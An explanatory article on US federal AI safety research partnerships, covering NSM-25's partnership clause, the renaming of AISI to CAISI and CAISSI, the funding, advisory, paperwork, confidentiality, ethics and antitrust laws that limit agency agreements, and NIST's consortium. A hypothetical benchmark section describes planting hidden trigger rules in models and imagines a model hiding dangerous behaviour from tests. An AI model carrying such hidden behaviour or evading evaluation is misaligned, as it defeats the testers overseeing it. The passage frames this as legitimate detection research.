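# US government partnerships for AI safety research: authorities, objectives and limits

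## What the 2024 memorandum told agencies to do

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems cause harm, through accident, malfunction or misuse, and how to prevent it. US federal agencies do some of this research in their own laboratories and fund more at universities. They also work jointly with outside bodies such as AI companies, universities and nonprofits, in arrangements that officials call partnerships. The term has no single legal meaning and can refer to any arrangement in which an agency and an outside body pool money, staff, data, models or facilities for a shared research aim.

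On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden ordered eight agencies to seek partnerships for AI safety research. The order is one sentence in the White House's long *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Through it, the president can direct how agencies use the powers and money Congress has already given them, but cannot add to either. President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026.

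### The wording of section 3.3(h)(i)

The order went to the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security; the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies; the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The group includes both the NSF, whose grant recipients routinely publish their results, and the NSA, most of whose work is secret. The order did not include the Department of Health and Human Services, the main federal funder of medical research, although the department has tasks elsewhere in section 3.3.

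Biden told the eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. He also directed that they "shall pursue partnerships as appropriate" with leading institutions in government, industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere that have expertise in the subject, with the aim of "accelerating technical and socio-technical progress in AI safety and trustworthiness". The word "shall" makes this a command, though most of the words around it soften it.

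The 2024 memorandum used the phrase "as appropriate" three times in two sentences, once about research and twice about partnerships. Each agency judged what was appropriate, so it could decide whether to have partners and whom to approach. On a literal reading, a department head who considered partnerships and concluded that none suited the department had complied.

Any partnership also had to be "consistent with existing authorities". An authority is a power that Congress has given an agency by statute, and a federal agency needs one for whatever it does; the absence of a prohibition is not enough. NSM-25 did not add to these powers. A laboratory could lend equipment to a company only if a statute allowed it, and the same was true of an agency accepting a company's money. Section 3.1(e)(v) directs several departments and the intelligence agencies to use their existing authorities to encourage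 investment in AI, and also to assess whether they need new ones. The partnership clause does not request such an assessment.

The verb "pursue" describes effort, so an agency that approached ten companies and secured no partnerships would still have pursued them. Faster progress is only the "objective", and the clause gives no baseline or measure for it, which makes failure hard to define. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reads another of the memorandum's verbs similarly. It takes "coordinate", in the passage on data centres and power lines, as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments held much of the real authority.

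NSM-25 defines AI safety but not trustworthiness, and Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) pointed out in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* that this gap lets each agency set its own minimum standard. The memorandum also did not require any particular mix of partners, so an agency could comply while working only with large AI companies and never with a university or a civil-liberties group.

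Section 8, the standard closing section, limited the memorandum further. Agencies had to carry it out only as far as the money Congress had appropriated allowed, and no outsider gained a right to enforce it in court. A university that offered its help and got no reply could not sue under it.

The sentence probably had some value. Many agencies already had the legal power to work with outsiders, but officials may hesitate to use a power they have. CSIS made this point about the government's own use of AI, noting that staff who fear breaking a rule they have never heard of tend to hold back, and that clear guidance from above reassures them. The same may be true of a laboratory's lawyer deciding whether to sign off on a joint project. But such a sentence only helps people who already want to act.

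### A firmer order in the same section

Section 3.3(e), a few pages earlier, contains a stricter instruction for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the Commerce Department's non-regulatory measurement and standards agency. Biden gave AISI 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models near the best performance of their time, before their developers released them to the public. The testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models able to do these things.

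Within the same 180 days, AISI also had to produce guidance for developers on measuring and managing such risks, and benchmarks or other methods for judging what models can do in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, it had to report to the president on what the tests had found, whether anything needed fixing and whether the fixes worked, and how reliable the testing methods were.

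Unlike the instructions above, the partnership clause sets no date, number of partnerships, product or report of its own. Neither the clause nor those instructions came with a budget. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), CSET research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks with deadlines for AISI and warned that the institute lacked significant funding or staff. An office in that position is likely to do the work with deadlines first and leave the rest for later.

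Section 3.3(e) had limited force. The tests were voluntary for the companies and "subject to private sector cooperation", and the verb was again "pursue". The timing also weakened it. The 180-day and 270-day deadlines fell on 22 April and 21 July 2025, but Biden left office on 20 January, so every dated task fell due under his successor. The day after the memorandum, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published a line-by-line commentary, *Noteworthy* (2024), in which Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the memorandum's ambitions depended on whether the next administration took them up.

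Partnerships fell under the memorandum's general reporting requirement. Section 6(b)(i) required the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to report to the White House every year, for at least five years, on what they had done about all their tasks under the memorandum. The NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had to supply their reports as appendices. The requirement covered six of the eight agencies, leaving out Homeland Security and the NSF. The reports went to the president, and section 6 does not require anyone to publish them. Parrish and colleagues reported that the American Civil Liberties Union objected to this kind of arrangement in general, complaining that opaque reporting left the national security agencies to police themselves.

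### Safety and security in separate clauses

Section 3.3(h)(ii), which directly follows the partnership order, applies to the same eight agencies and covers the security, robustness and reliability of AI systems. In NSM-25, AI security means protecting a system, including its training data and the model itself, against attack, theft and damage. AI safety means limiting the harm that the system and its uses may do to people. Security fails if a foreign intelligence service copies a company's model from its servers. Safety can fail while security remains intact, for example if a customer uses the model exactly as its maker intended and gets advice that injures someone. The two overlap because a thief may misuse a stolen model, and the memorandum's definition of safety includes malicious use.

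The two orders also differ in wording. Agencies "shall" partner with other agencies, industry, civil society and academia on security, but need only pursue partnerships on safety. Both orders include the usual qualifier "as appropriate". Agencies had to publish something only under the security clause, which required the Defense Department, the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue unclassified guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems and how to avoid them.

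### Why the government wanted partners

In the memorandum's opening, Biden cited radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion as examples of American success. The government had paid for or steered the development of those technologies, but Michael Depp, a research associate at CNAS, noted that AI is different. Private companies had most of the computing power and engineering skill behind the leading models, as the White House acknowledged in section 1(d). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that "private companies are leading the development of AI, not the government," in remarks quoted by CSIS.

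Chilukuri argued that the government has neither an owner's control over frontier AI companies nor a main customer's leverage. The government ran the Manhattan Project in a few of its own laboratories, and private arms companies depend on it as a customer. Frontier AI companies, however, pay for their own research and sell mostly to other private firms and to foreign governments. Chilukuri concluded that Washington therefore needed a new model of cooperation and information-sharing with them.

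Before release, a model sits on its developer's computers, and outsiders cannot examine it unless the developer lets them. NSM-25 does not give the government the power to compel access, so a company could refuse a test even if the government wanted it to find out how dangerous the model is.

The companies also stood to gain. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET, said that technology companies know a great deal about AI, while the government knows more about hostile states and terrorists. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A company can hardly check on its own whether its model reveals weapons secrets, because its staff are not allowed to see them. This probably helps explain why the industry did not resist. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, praised the prominent role Biden had given AISI and said the institute would set up the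 sort of public-private partnership that could improve the security of AI models.

### Technical and socio-technical progress

The memorandum does not define "socio-technical", although socio-technical work is half of the stated aim. Researchers usually use "technical" for work on the AI system alone and "socio-technical" for work on the system together with the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it.

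Suppose a hospital buys a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. On old patient records it misjudges 5 patients in every 100. A nurse checks each ranking, and when she is fresh she catches 4 of the 5 mistakes, so one patient in 100 waits too long. At the end of a twelve-hour shift she accepts whatever appears on the screen, and now 5 patients in 100 wait too long. The model has not changed at all, and another test on old records would again find 5 errors in 100. (The numbers are invented.)

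A technical project would try to cut the model's errors from 5 to 3. A socio-technical project would find out when and why nurses stop checking, and then try a different screen, a shorter shift or a rule about second opinions. An agency needs partners with models and computing power for the technical project, but for the socio-technical project it needs a hospital, its staff and probably its patients, which an AI company can't provide.

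The memorandum covers problems like the tired nurse's. Its definition of AI safety includes harm from models, from the larger systems that contain them and from "the ways in which they are used". Some of the risks listed in section 4.2(c), on the government's own use of AI, resemble those in the hospital: operators who do not understand a system's limits, staff who rely on it too much ("automation bias"), and tools that fit badly into human routines.

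Section 3.3(h)(i) ends with examples of research that the eight agencies might take up. They are suggestions, since the verb is "may include". Some are mainly technical:

- interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer;
- formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires;
- privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers learn from sensitive data without seeing individual records.

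The other topics involve people: ways to reduce risks to civil liberties and human rights, how humans and AI systems work together, and the effects of detecting and labelling synthetic content, such as faked videos of politicians or sexual images made without the subject's consent. The memorandum uses the word "socio-technical" for the last topic, which includes both whether software can spot a fake video and how labels affect the audience. If viewers get used to warnings on fakes, they may come to trust any fake that the software missed, and a politician may find it easier to dismiss a genuine recording.

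### The legal forms a partnership can take

NSM-25 created no new type of agreement, so an agency that wanted a partner had to use a type already available to it. These agreements differ mainly in what the parties provide and how firmly each is bound. Each type has legal limits, and some are not available to every agency.

| Instrument | What it is |
|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | A written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, usually without binding duties or payment |
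| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | A contract under which a federal laboratory may give a partner staff, facilities and property, but no money |
| Grant | Money for work with a public purpose, which the recipient carries out largely on its own |
| Cooperative agreement | Money for the same kind of work, with agency staff taking a substantial part in it |
| Procurement contract | A purchase of goods or services for the government's own use |
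| Other transaction | A research or prototype agreement outside most procurement and grant rules, open only to agencies that Congress has authorised to use it |
| Gift | Money, property or services that an outside body gives to an agency |
| Prize | A payment to whoever wins a competition or reaches a published goal |

AISI's successor at NIST has used at least two of these forms. It signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit. It also has an MOU with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems when agencies buy them. Government agencies commonly use MOUs for arrangements with each other.

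### Two memoranda and three names for one office

AISI has changed its name twice since Biden signed NSM-25. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST, according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

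A year later Trump replaced NSM-25 with his own memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which has a narrower partnership clause about securing AI technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* dates the signing to 5 June.

The office's name changed a second time after a 2026 executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, in which Trump told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". The order's text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever the old one covered and lets older documents keep their wording. Within two weeks, a Reuters story published by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*,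 called the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The office is still the industry's main point of contact for testing after both changes, according to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But the page now lists only risks related to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and foreign influence for evaluation, and omits civil rights and privacy, which Biden had included in AISI's voluntary testing "as appropriate".

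- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues NSM-25; the office is AISI.
- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".
- **By 12 October 2026:** CAISI has become CAISSI.

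## The laws that decide what an agency may agree to

The statutes behind the phrase "existing authorities" predate NSM-25 and stayed in force after Trump rescinded it. Some give an agency a power, such as signing a research agreement or accepting a gift. Others limit how officials use those powers, and most of the limits apply across the government. Congress passed one of the most important in 1849.

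Suppose NIST wants a benchmark for interpretability methods. The project team trains 100 small models and plants a hidden rule in 60 of them, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a question mentions Denver. Researchers then try to find the rules by inspecting the models' inner workings. A method that finds 45 of the 60 rules scores 75%.

NIST has three partners in mind. A frontier developer would supply one of its own unreleased models with a rule planted in it, along with engineers and computing power. A university would design the rules and train the small models. A nonprofit would run the website where researchers submit their answers. (The project and its numbers are invented.)

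### NIST's power to do the work

NIST's lawyers would first look for a statute that permits the project. One is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. It allows NIST's director to support research on measuring trustworthy AI, including "benchmarks for accuracy, transparency, verifiability, and safety assurance". The same section requires NIST to define interpretability, along with fairness, bias and ethics, for its voluntary risk management framework. In 2022, Congress also allowed the director to set up testbeds with companies and universities to study how AI systems fail.

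Paragraph (b)(5) lets the director sign contracts, CRADAs, grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions, on terms the director considers appropriate, if they further the purposes of "this division". That phrase looks like a drafting error, because the section is in a 1901 statute that has no such division. The Code's editors think Congress probably meant the part of the 2021 defence policy law that contained the AI Act. An agreement on an interpretability benchmark would easily qualify under that reading.

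Most of these provisions permit NIST to act, and they do not bind anyone outside it. The director cannot use section 278h-1 to demand a model from a developer, and the risk framework cannot require anyone to use a particular product.

Congress also authorised $64 million for this work in fiscal 2021, rising by about 10% a year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, the last year listed. An authorisation sets out what Congress may later provide, and NIST can spend only what an appropriations act provides. NIST's powers therefore did not end with the listed amounts. In 2022 Congress separately told the director to keep carrying out the Act's activities, in the *Artificial intelligence* section of title 42 of the U.S. Code. NIST would have to pay for the benchmark out of whatever it receives each year.

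### Money and free help

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or promise more than Congress has appropriated, or to promise money before Congress has appropriated it. Congress passed the first version in 1870, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies had been overspending or using up their money early, which put pressure on lawmakers to provide more. Under the act, NIST could not, for example, guarantee a university three years of funding from a one-year appropriation, but it could fund the first year and make the rest depend on later appropriations.

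An open-ended promise also breaks the Act. If an official agreed that NIST would cover all the developer's losses from a leak of the model, that promise would commit the government to a bill of unknown size. Officials who violate the Act face discipline, and those who do so knowingly and wilfully can go to prison for up to two years. The agency must report every violation to the president and Congress and send a copy to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

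The U.S. Code's *Limitation on voluntary services* (2011) also bars officials from accepting unpaid services beyond what the law authorises, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. The concern is that a volunteer may later demand payment. In *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014), GAO found that the Treasury had broken this rule by using four unpaid helpers for between four and fourteen months each. Three wrote daily briefings on European financial markets. Treasury's lawyers argued that all four had waived payment orally, but GAO accepts only a written agreement, signed before the work starts, stating that the helper expects no pay and gives up any future claim to it. Even a written waiver is invalid if a statute fixes the pay for the job.

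So if one of the developer's engineers came to help at NIST for six months, an informal understanding about pay would not be enough. NIST could get a signed waiver before she started, or use a "no-cost contract", under which the agency owes nothing and the contractor expects nothing. A CRADA separately permits a partner's staff to contribute.

Cash is harder for an agency to accept than labour. The 1849 miscellaneous receipts statute requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury "as soon as practicable". The money then belongs to the general fund and can be withdrawn only through an appropriation. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* that the purpose is to keep agencies dependent on Congress for their budgets. If the developer sent NIST $500,000 to hire more testers, NIST would have to deposit it in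 the Treasury unless a statute allowed NIST to keep it.

Lawyers call the wider principle the rule against augmentation. GAO explains in its handbook on appropriations law that an appropriation also sets the size of a programme, so an agency that adds outside money is running a bigger programme than Congress approved. No single statute contains the rule, and GAO derives it from the miscellaneous receipts statute, the criminal ban on outsiders paying federal salaries, and the law that restricts appropriations to their intended purposes.

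An agency can improperly augment its budget even if the money never passes through its hands. GAO held that the Small Business Administration had done so when it hired a contractor, charged lenders a fee to cover the cost, and had the lenders pay the contractor directly. GAO allowed a similar arrangement at the General Services Administration (GSA), in which property brokers found offices for agencies and earned commissions from landlords. It did so because the brokers expected no payment from GSA, GSA did not require the landlords to pay, and an unpaid broker had no claim against GSA.

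By the same reasoning, NIST could not hire the nonprofit to run the benchmark website and then order the developer to pay the invoice. It could probably let the nonprofit run the site under a no-cost contract, with donors covering the nonprofit's expenses.

Gifts are the main way around these restrictions. Anyone may give money to the United States as a whole, and it goes to the Treasury, but an individual agency may keep a gift for its own use only if a statute allows it. For the Commerce Department, that statute is section 1522 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. It allows the commerce secretary to accept gifts of property that help the department's work, and to hold gifts of money in a separate Treasury fund. The department must use a gift as nearly as possible on the donor's terms.

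The developer could therefore give NIST computer chips or even cash, but only if it got nothing in exchange, because GAO defines a gift as a transfer "without any consideration". A film company's fee for shooting in a national park did not meet that definition, and neither would $500,000 that the developer paid for a seat on the panel that chooses the hidden rules. A general power to accept gifts also may not cover gifts that bring large future costs. A rack of donated servers that NIST would have to power and maintain for ten years could well be one.

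An agency without a gift statute can accept much less. In 1991 GAO let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated rail and road freight, allow carriers to install computers at its headquarters so that people could read the carriers' electronic price lists. But GAO suggested that if staff also used the computers for word processing, this would improperly augment the Commission's budget, and it told the Commission to set up controls to prevent such use.

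### Which agreement fits which partner

The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1978 determines what kind of agreement an agency uses when it pays someone. If the agency is mainly acquiring goods or services for the government's own use, it needs a procurement contract. If it is mainly supporting someone else's work for a public purpose, it needs a cooperative agreement when it will be substantially involved in that work and a grant when it will not (31 U.S.C. §§ 6304–6305, 2022).

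The Act does not authorise any spending. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reminds staff in its guidance that the power to fund a project has to come from another law, such as the Clean Air Act. NIST's power to fund projects comes from section 278h-1.

| Partner | What it would do | Agreement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supply a model, engineers and computing power | CRADA | The developer bears its own costs; NIST may not pay it |
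| University | Design the hidden rules together with NIST scientists | Cooperative agreement | NIST pays the university |
| Nonprofit | Run the public website as a joint venture with NIST | Joint project agreement | NIST and the nonprofit share the cost fairly |

Small changes in the work would call for a different type of agreement. If the university wanted to design the rules itself and send NIST a report at the end, NIST should use a grant. If NIST mainly wanted a private set of test models for its own evaluations, it would be buying a product under the federal purchasing rules, which normally require competition between bidders. An agency that labels a purchase as a grant to avoid those rules can face a protest from a company that wanted the work.

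The nonprofit's agreement relies on another Commerce Department power, section 1525 of the U.S. Code. It lets the secretary carry out joint projects with nonprofits, research organisations and public bodies if the parties divide the cost equitably. The section does not list commercial companies, so the developer needs a different agreement. NIST could also try to put all three partners into one "other transaction", since section 278h-1 mentions that form. It could describe the whole plan in an MOU, but it would still need the other agreements.

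### When partners become an advisory committee

Once NIST has its agreements, it will want the partners to meet, and those meetings could accidentally violate the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Congress passed the Act in 1972 because it had lost track of how many outside committees were advising officials and what they were telling them. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service report by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), the Act generally covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or "utilizes" for advice, provided at least one member comes from outside the federal government. A group is "utilized" only if federal officials actually manage or control it.

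Setting up a new advisory committee is slow. Under the current rule, the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the agency head must first explain in writing to the General Services Administration why the committee is essential and why no existing source could give the same advice. The agency must also plan for a fair balance of viewpoints and announce the committee in the Federal Register, normally at least seven days before filing a charter with Congress and several other offices. The committee may not meet until the charter is filed. It must then generally hold open meetings and let the public see its records, and it expires after two years unless it is renewed or a statute sets another term.

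Most of the benchmark team's meetings would fall outside FACA. The Act does not cover groups that exchange facts with officials, meetings where each person gives individual advice, or meetings where an agency helps the private sector write guidance for itself. It would not cover a weekly call about faulty code, or a workshop where 30 researchers each criticise the scoring.

FACA would become a problem if NIST asked the three partners to jointly recommend the score a method must reach before the government relies on it. They would then be giving collective advice on federal policy as a group that NIST had assembled. NIST could instead ask each partner separately, charter a committee, or leave the question to a group that the nonprofit had created and ran without federal control. Congress can exempt a partnership from FACA by statute, as it did for a Department of Health and Human Services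 partnership against health-care fraud, but section 278h-1 contains no such exemption. The Director of National Intelligence can avoid FACA more easily, by exempting the office's own committees on national security grounds.

In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright convened a small Climate Working Group, which wrote a report on climate science. Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued. On 30 January 2026 Judge William G. Young rejected the government's position and ruled that the working group was subject to FACA, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). He found that the working group had gone beyond exchanging facts and had given the department "advice and recommendations", according to a passage quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s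 Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*.

The judge issued a formal declaration and accepted that the government had repaired the harm by releasing the group's records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. This was a mild remedy for the government, but a developer that had spoken freely in private might not consider publication of the records mild.

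### Asking ten people the same question

The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency asks ten or more people or organisations identical questions within twelve months, even if answering is voluntary. The agency must publish its plan, invite comments, and get approval and a control number from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The two comment periods last 60 and then 30 days, so approval normally takes at least three months, plus the time to draft the questions and answer the comments.

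Under the eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), a company counts as one respondent however many of its employees help with the answers. But NIST could not avoid clearance by writing to the only eight firms that build frontier models, because OMB presumes that questions sent to most of an industry reach ten or more respondents.

A cooperative agreement lets NIST be more closely involved in the research than a grant would, but it also brings more paperwork. Suppose the university wants to send 40 researchers the same questionnaire about which hidden rules would make a fair test. Under the cooperative agreement, NIST counts as the survey's sponsor and has to get clearance. Under a grant, the survey would need clearance only if NIST had specifically asked for the survey or the grant terms required NIST to approve it.

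NIST can lawfully avoid this Act's requirements in some cases. It can hold 40 unscripted conversations, since the questions would not be identical, publish a general request for comments in the Federal Register, or ask its questions at a public meeting. Tests of people's knowledge or abilities are also generally exempt, which might cover a study of whether people who read an explanation of a model can predict what it will do next. Intelligence activities are entirely exempt, so the Act would restrict the NSA far less than NIST.

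### What can stay confidential

The developer will want to know who can see its model. Anyone may request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The Court did not decide whether the promise is required, so a careful developer would get it in writing and mark each sensitive file.

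If somebody later requests those files, NIST would normally have to tell the developer and give it a chance to object. If NIST decides to release them anyway, the developer can sue to stop it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can get up to a year in prison and must be fired.

Neither law covers everything in the project:

- **The developer's own material.** Its model design and training methods can stay confidential.
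- **Scores that NIST staff produce.** NIST did not obtain these from a company, so Exemption 4 generally does not protect them unless they would reveal the developer's secrets. The CRADA statute lets a laboratory withhold some jointly produced results for up to five years.
- **Files that never reach NIST.** FOIA applies to agency records, so the developer could reduce its exposure by letting NIST staff examine the model on the company's computers.
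- **What the university's students see.** The Trade Secrets Act binds federal employees and a few others, but not graduate students. The developer would need a nondisclosure agreement with the university.

These protections can hinder safety research. Suppose NIST finds, while building the benchmark, that the developer's model hides dangerous behaviour that current methods miss. Other developers and the public would want to know, but the evidence may consist largely of trade secrets. The partners should settle who may publish what before the work starts, because the developer will have little reason to agree to publication after a bad result.

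### Staff with ties to a company

Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for a federal employee to take a substantial part in a specific matter that affects their own financial interests. It also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. The rule on job negotiations may matter most in AI, where people often move between government and companies. If a NIST scientist were helping to choose a developer for the benchmark and began job talks with one of the candidates, she would have to withdraw from the choice, even if she owned no shares and would have chosen the same company anyway.

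She could also ask for a waiver, which her agency may grant if it decides the interest is too small to affect her judgement. If she instead moved from the developer to NIST, ethics rules would normally bar her from working on agreements with her old employer for a year unless NIST authorised her to take part. The developer could not supplement her government salary, because section 209 of the same title forbids outsiders to pay federal employees for their official work.

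Conflict-of-interest safeguards are weaker for university staff. Section 208 does not apply to a professor who designs the hidden rules while consulting for the developer, because the professor is not a federal employee. Federal grant rules require the university to disclose potential conflicts in writing, but NIST would have to write any stricter limits into the agreement. Without such limits, the developer might learn the hidden rules from its consultant.

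### When rival developers join

Antitrust law hardly matters when the project has only one developer. If a second joins, the two are competitors, and their cooperation must comply with section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Building a test together is unlikely to violate it, but agreeing on prices would. Sharing release dates or refusing to do business with firms whose models score badly might also violate it.

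A promise by both developers to hold back any model that fails the benchmark is the hardest case, because it might make people safer but would also limit competition. Its safety purpose may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to dangerous buildings. NIST's presence would not protect the companies either, because the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that tacit approval from officials gives no immunity.

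The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by its actual effects on competition and may not condemn it automatically. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a successful private plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, instead of the usual three times as much. But the Act does not stop the government from suing, and it does not cover exchanges of price or sales information that the research doesn't reasonably require. It probably wouldn't cover the promise to hold back models either.

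### Needless friction or protection against capture

The best evidence that these rules cause needless delay concerns the Paperwork Reduction Act. *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Mechanick 2025), a report for the Niskanen Center, a Washington advocacy group, argues that the Act's public comment periods cause enormous delays and rarely produce useful comments. Agencies postpone or abandon surveys that would have improved their policies, and they make matters worse by reading the Act too cautiously. Mechanick, who used to work in the OMB office that reviews agencies' requests to collect information, would keep a single 30-day comment period, drop it in some cases, and let approvals last five years instead of three.

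But he does not want to abolish the reviews. He reports that they sometimes cut unnecessary paperwork substantially, although only a small share of current surveys benefit. He also gives a reason for caution about complaints of delay. In 1973, after an Arab oil embargo, critics blamed OMB's paperwork reviews for holding up federal investigations of the oil and gas industry, and Congress took away OMB's power over independent regulators. The Federal Trade Commission, which ran one of the investigations, said the change made no significant difference to its speed.

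The argument for the other rules is that they guard against capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to examine. The Senate committee behind FACA warned in 1972 that advisers working out of public view could exert influence "not in the public interest" (quoted in Stuessy and Marchsteiner). GAO raised a similar concern about gifts in a 1980 study. It found that 41 agencies had received $21.6 million in gift revenue in one year, and pointed out that such money weakens congressional oversight because it bypasses the appropriations process.

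That danger is easy to see in the benchmark project. A developer that paid the testers' salaries, chose the hidden rules and advised NIST in private on the passing score could produce a test that its own model was sure to do well on. The money, ethics and advisory rules each block part of this, and complying with them mostly takes some careful drafting. A three-month wait to send 40 researchers a questionnaire is much harder to justify, especially when the models may be out of date by the time the answers arrive.

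The rules do little to limit a developer's strongest form of influence, its control over access to its model. A company that dislikes its score can decline to join the next round of testing. An official who knows this may soften a report even if the company has offered no money, job or formal advice.

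## The NIST consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits

In November 2023, a year before Biden signed NSM-25, NIST invited companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies to form a consortium to work out how to measure whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. More than 280 organisations joined, making it the largest of the government's AI safety partnerships by membership.

### Six hundred letters

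NIST published its recruitment notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), three days after a Biden executive order gave it a long list of tasks in AI. NIST proposed a "new measurement science" because it wanted methods that many organisations could use with comparable results. Two teams that test the same AI model for the same fault can easily get different scores because they word the questions or grade the answers differently.

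The notice listed nine tasks. Most were technical, such as developing benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, shared test environments, tools for authenticating digital content, and better methods of red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). One was socio-technical and involved studying how people make sense of AI and use it in different settings.

Applicants had to send a letter describing their role, their expertise and what they would contribute, such as data, models, products or meeting rooms. NIST said it would choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. This was an unusual way to choose research partners, but it spared officials from having to rank rival companies. NIST received more than 600 letters in 75 days, and the consortium had over 200 members when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced its launch on 8 February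 2024. NIST placed the consortium under AISI. By December it had more than 290 members, fewer than half of those who had sent letters. Some of the others may have been ineligible or unwilling to sign the agreement.

The member list that NIST updated in October 2026 includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with small research organisations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research. It also includes arms manufacturers, banks, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the New York Public Library, the State of Kansas's technology office and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is also listed, although TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* noted its absence at the launch.

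### What members sign

Every member signs the same cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), according to NIST's slides for prospective applicants. Congress created this kind of contract in 1986, mainly to help companies turn federal laboratories' discoveries into products.

Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code bars the laboratory from paying its partner but allows the partner to give the laboratory money. The laboratory may keep that money and use it to hire people, despite the miscellaneous receipts rule. The statute also requires laboratory directors to give special consideration to small businesses. For partners under foreign control, directors may consider whether the foreign government lets American organisations take part in similar research.

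NIST published a template of the consortium's agreement in December 2023. Its main terms were:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Payment by NIST | None |
| Member's contribution | $1,000 a year, plus work |
| Inventions | Go into the public domain |
| Joint results | Members have 30 days to review them |
| Leaving | Either side may end the agreement on 30 days' notice |
| Amendments | NIST may end the agreement of a member that refuses one |

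NIST mainly wanted labour from members, and the fee was too small to matter to its finances. With 290 members, the fee would have brought in $290,000 a year, perhaps enough for one or two researchers. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* put NIST's annual budget at just over $1.6 billion. NIST may since have dropped the fee. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of a later notice, describes joining as free, though that may refer only to applying.

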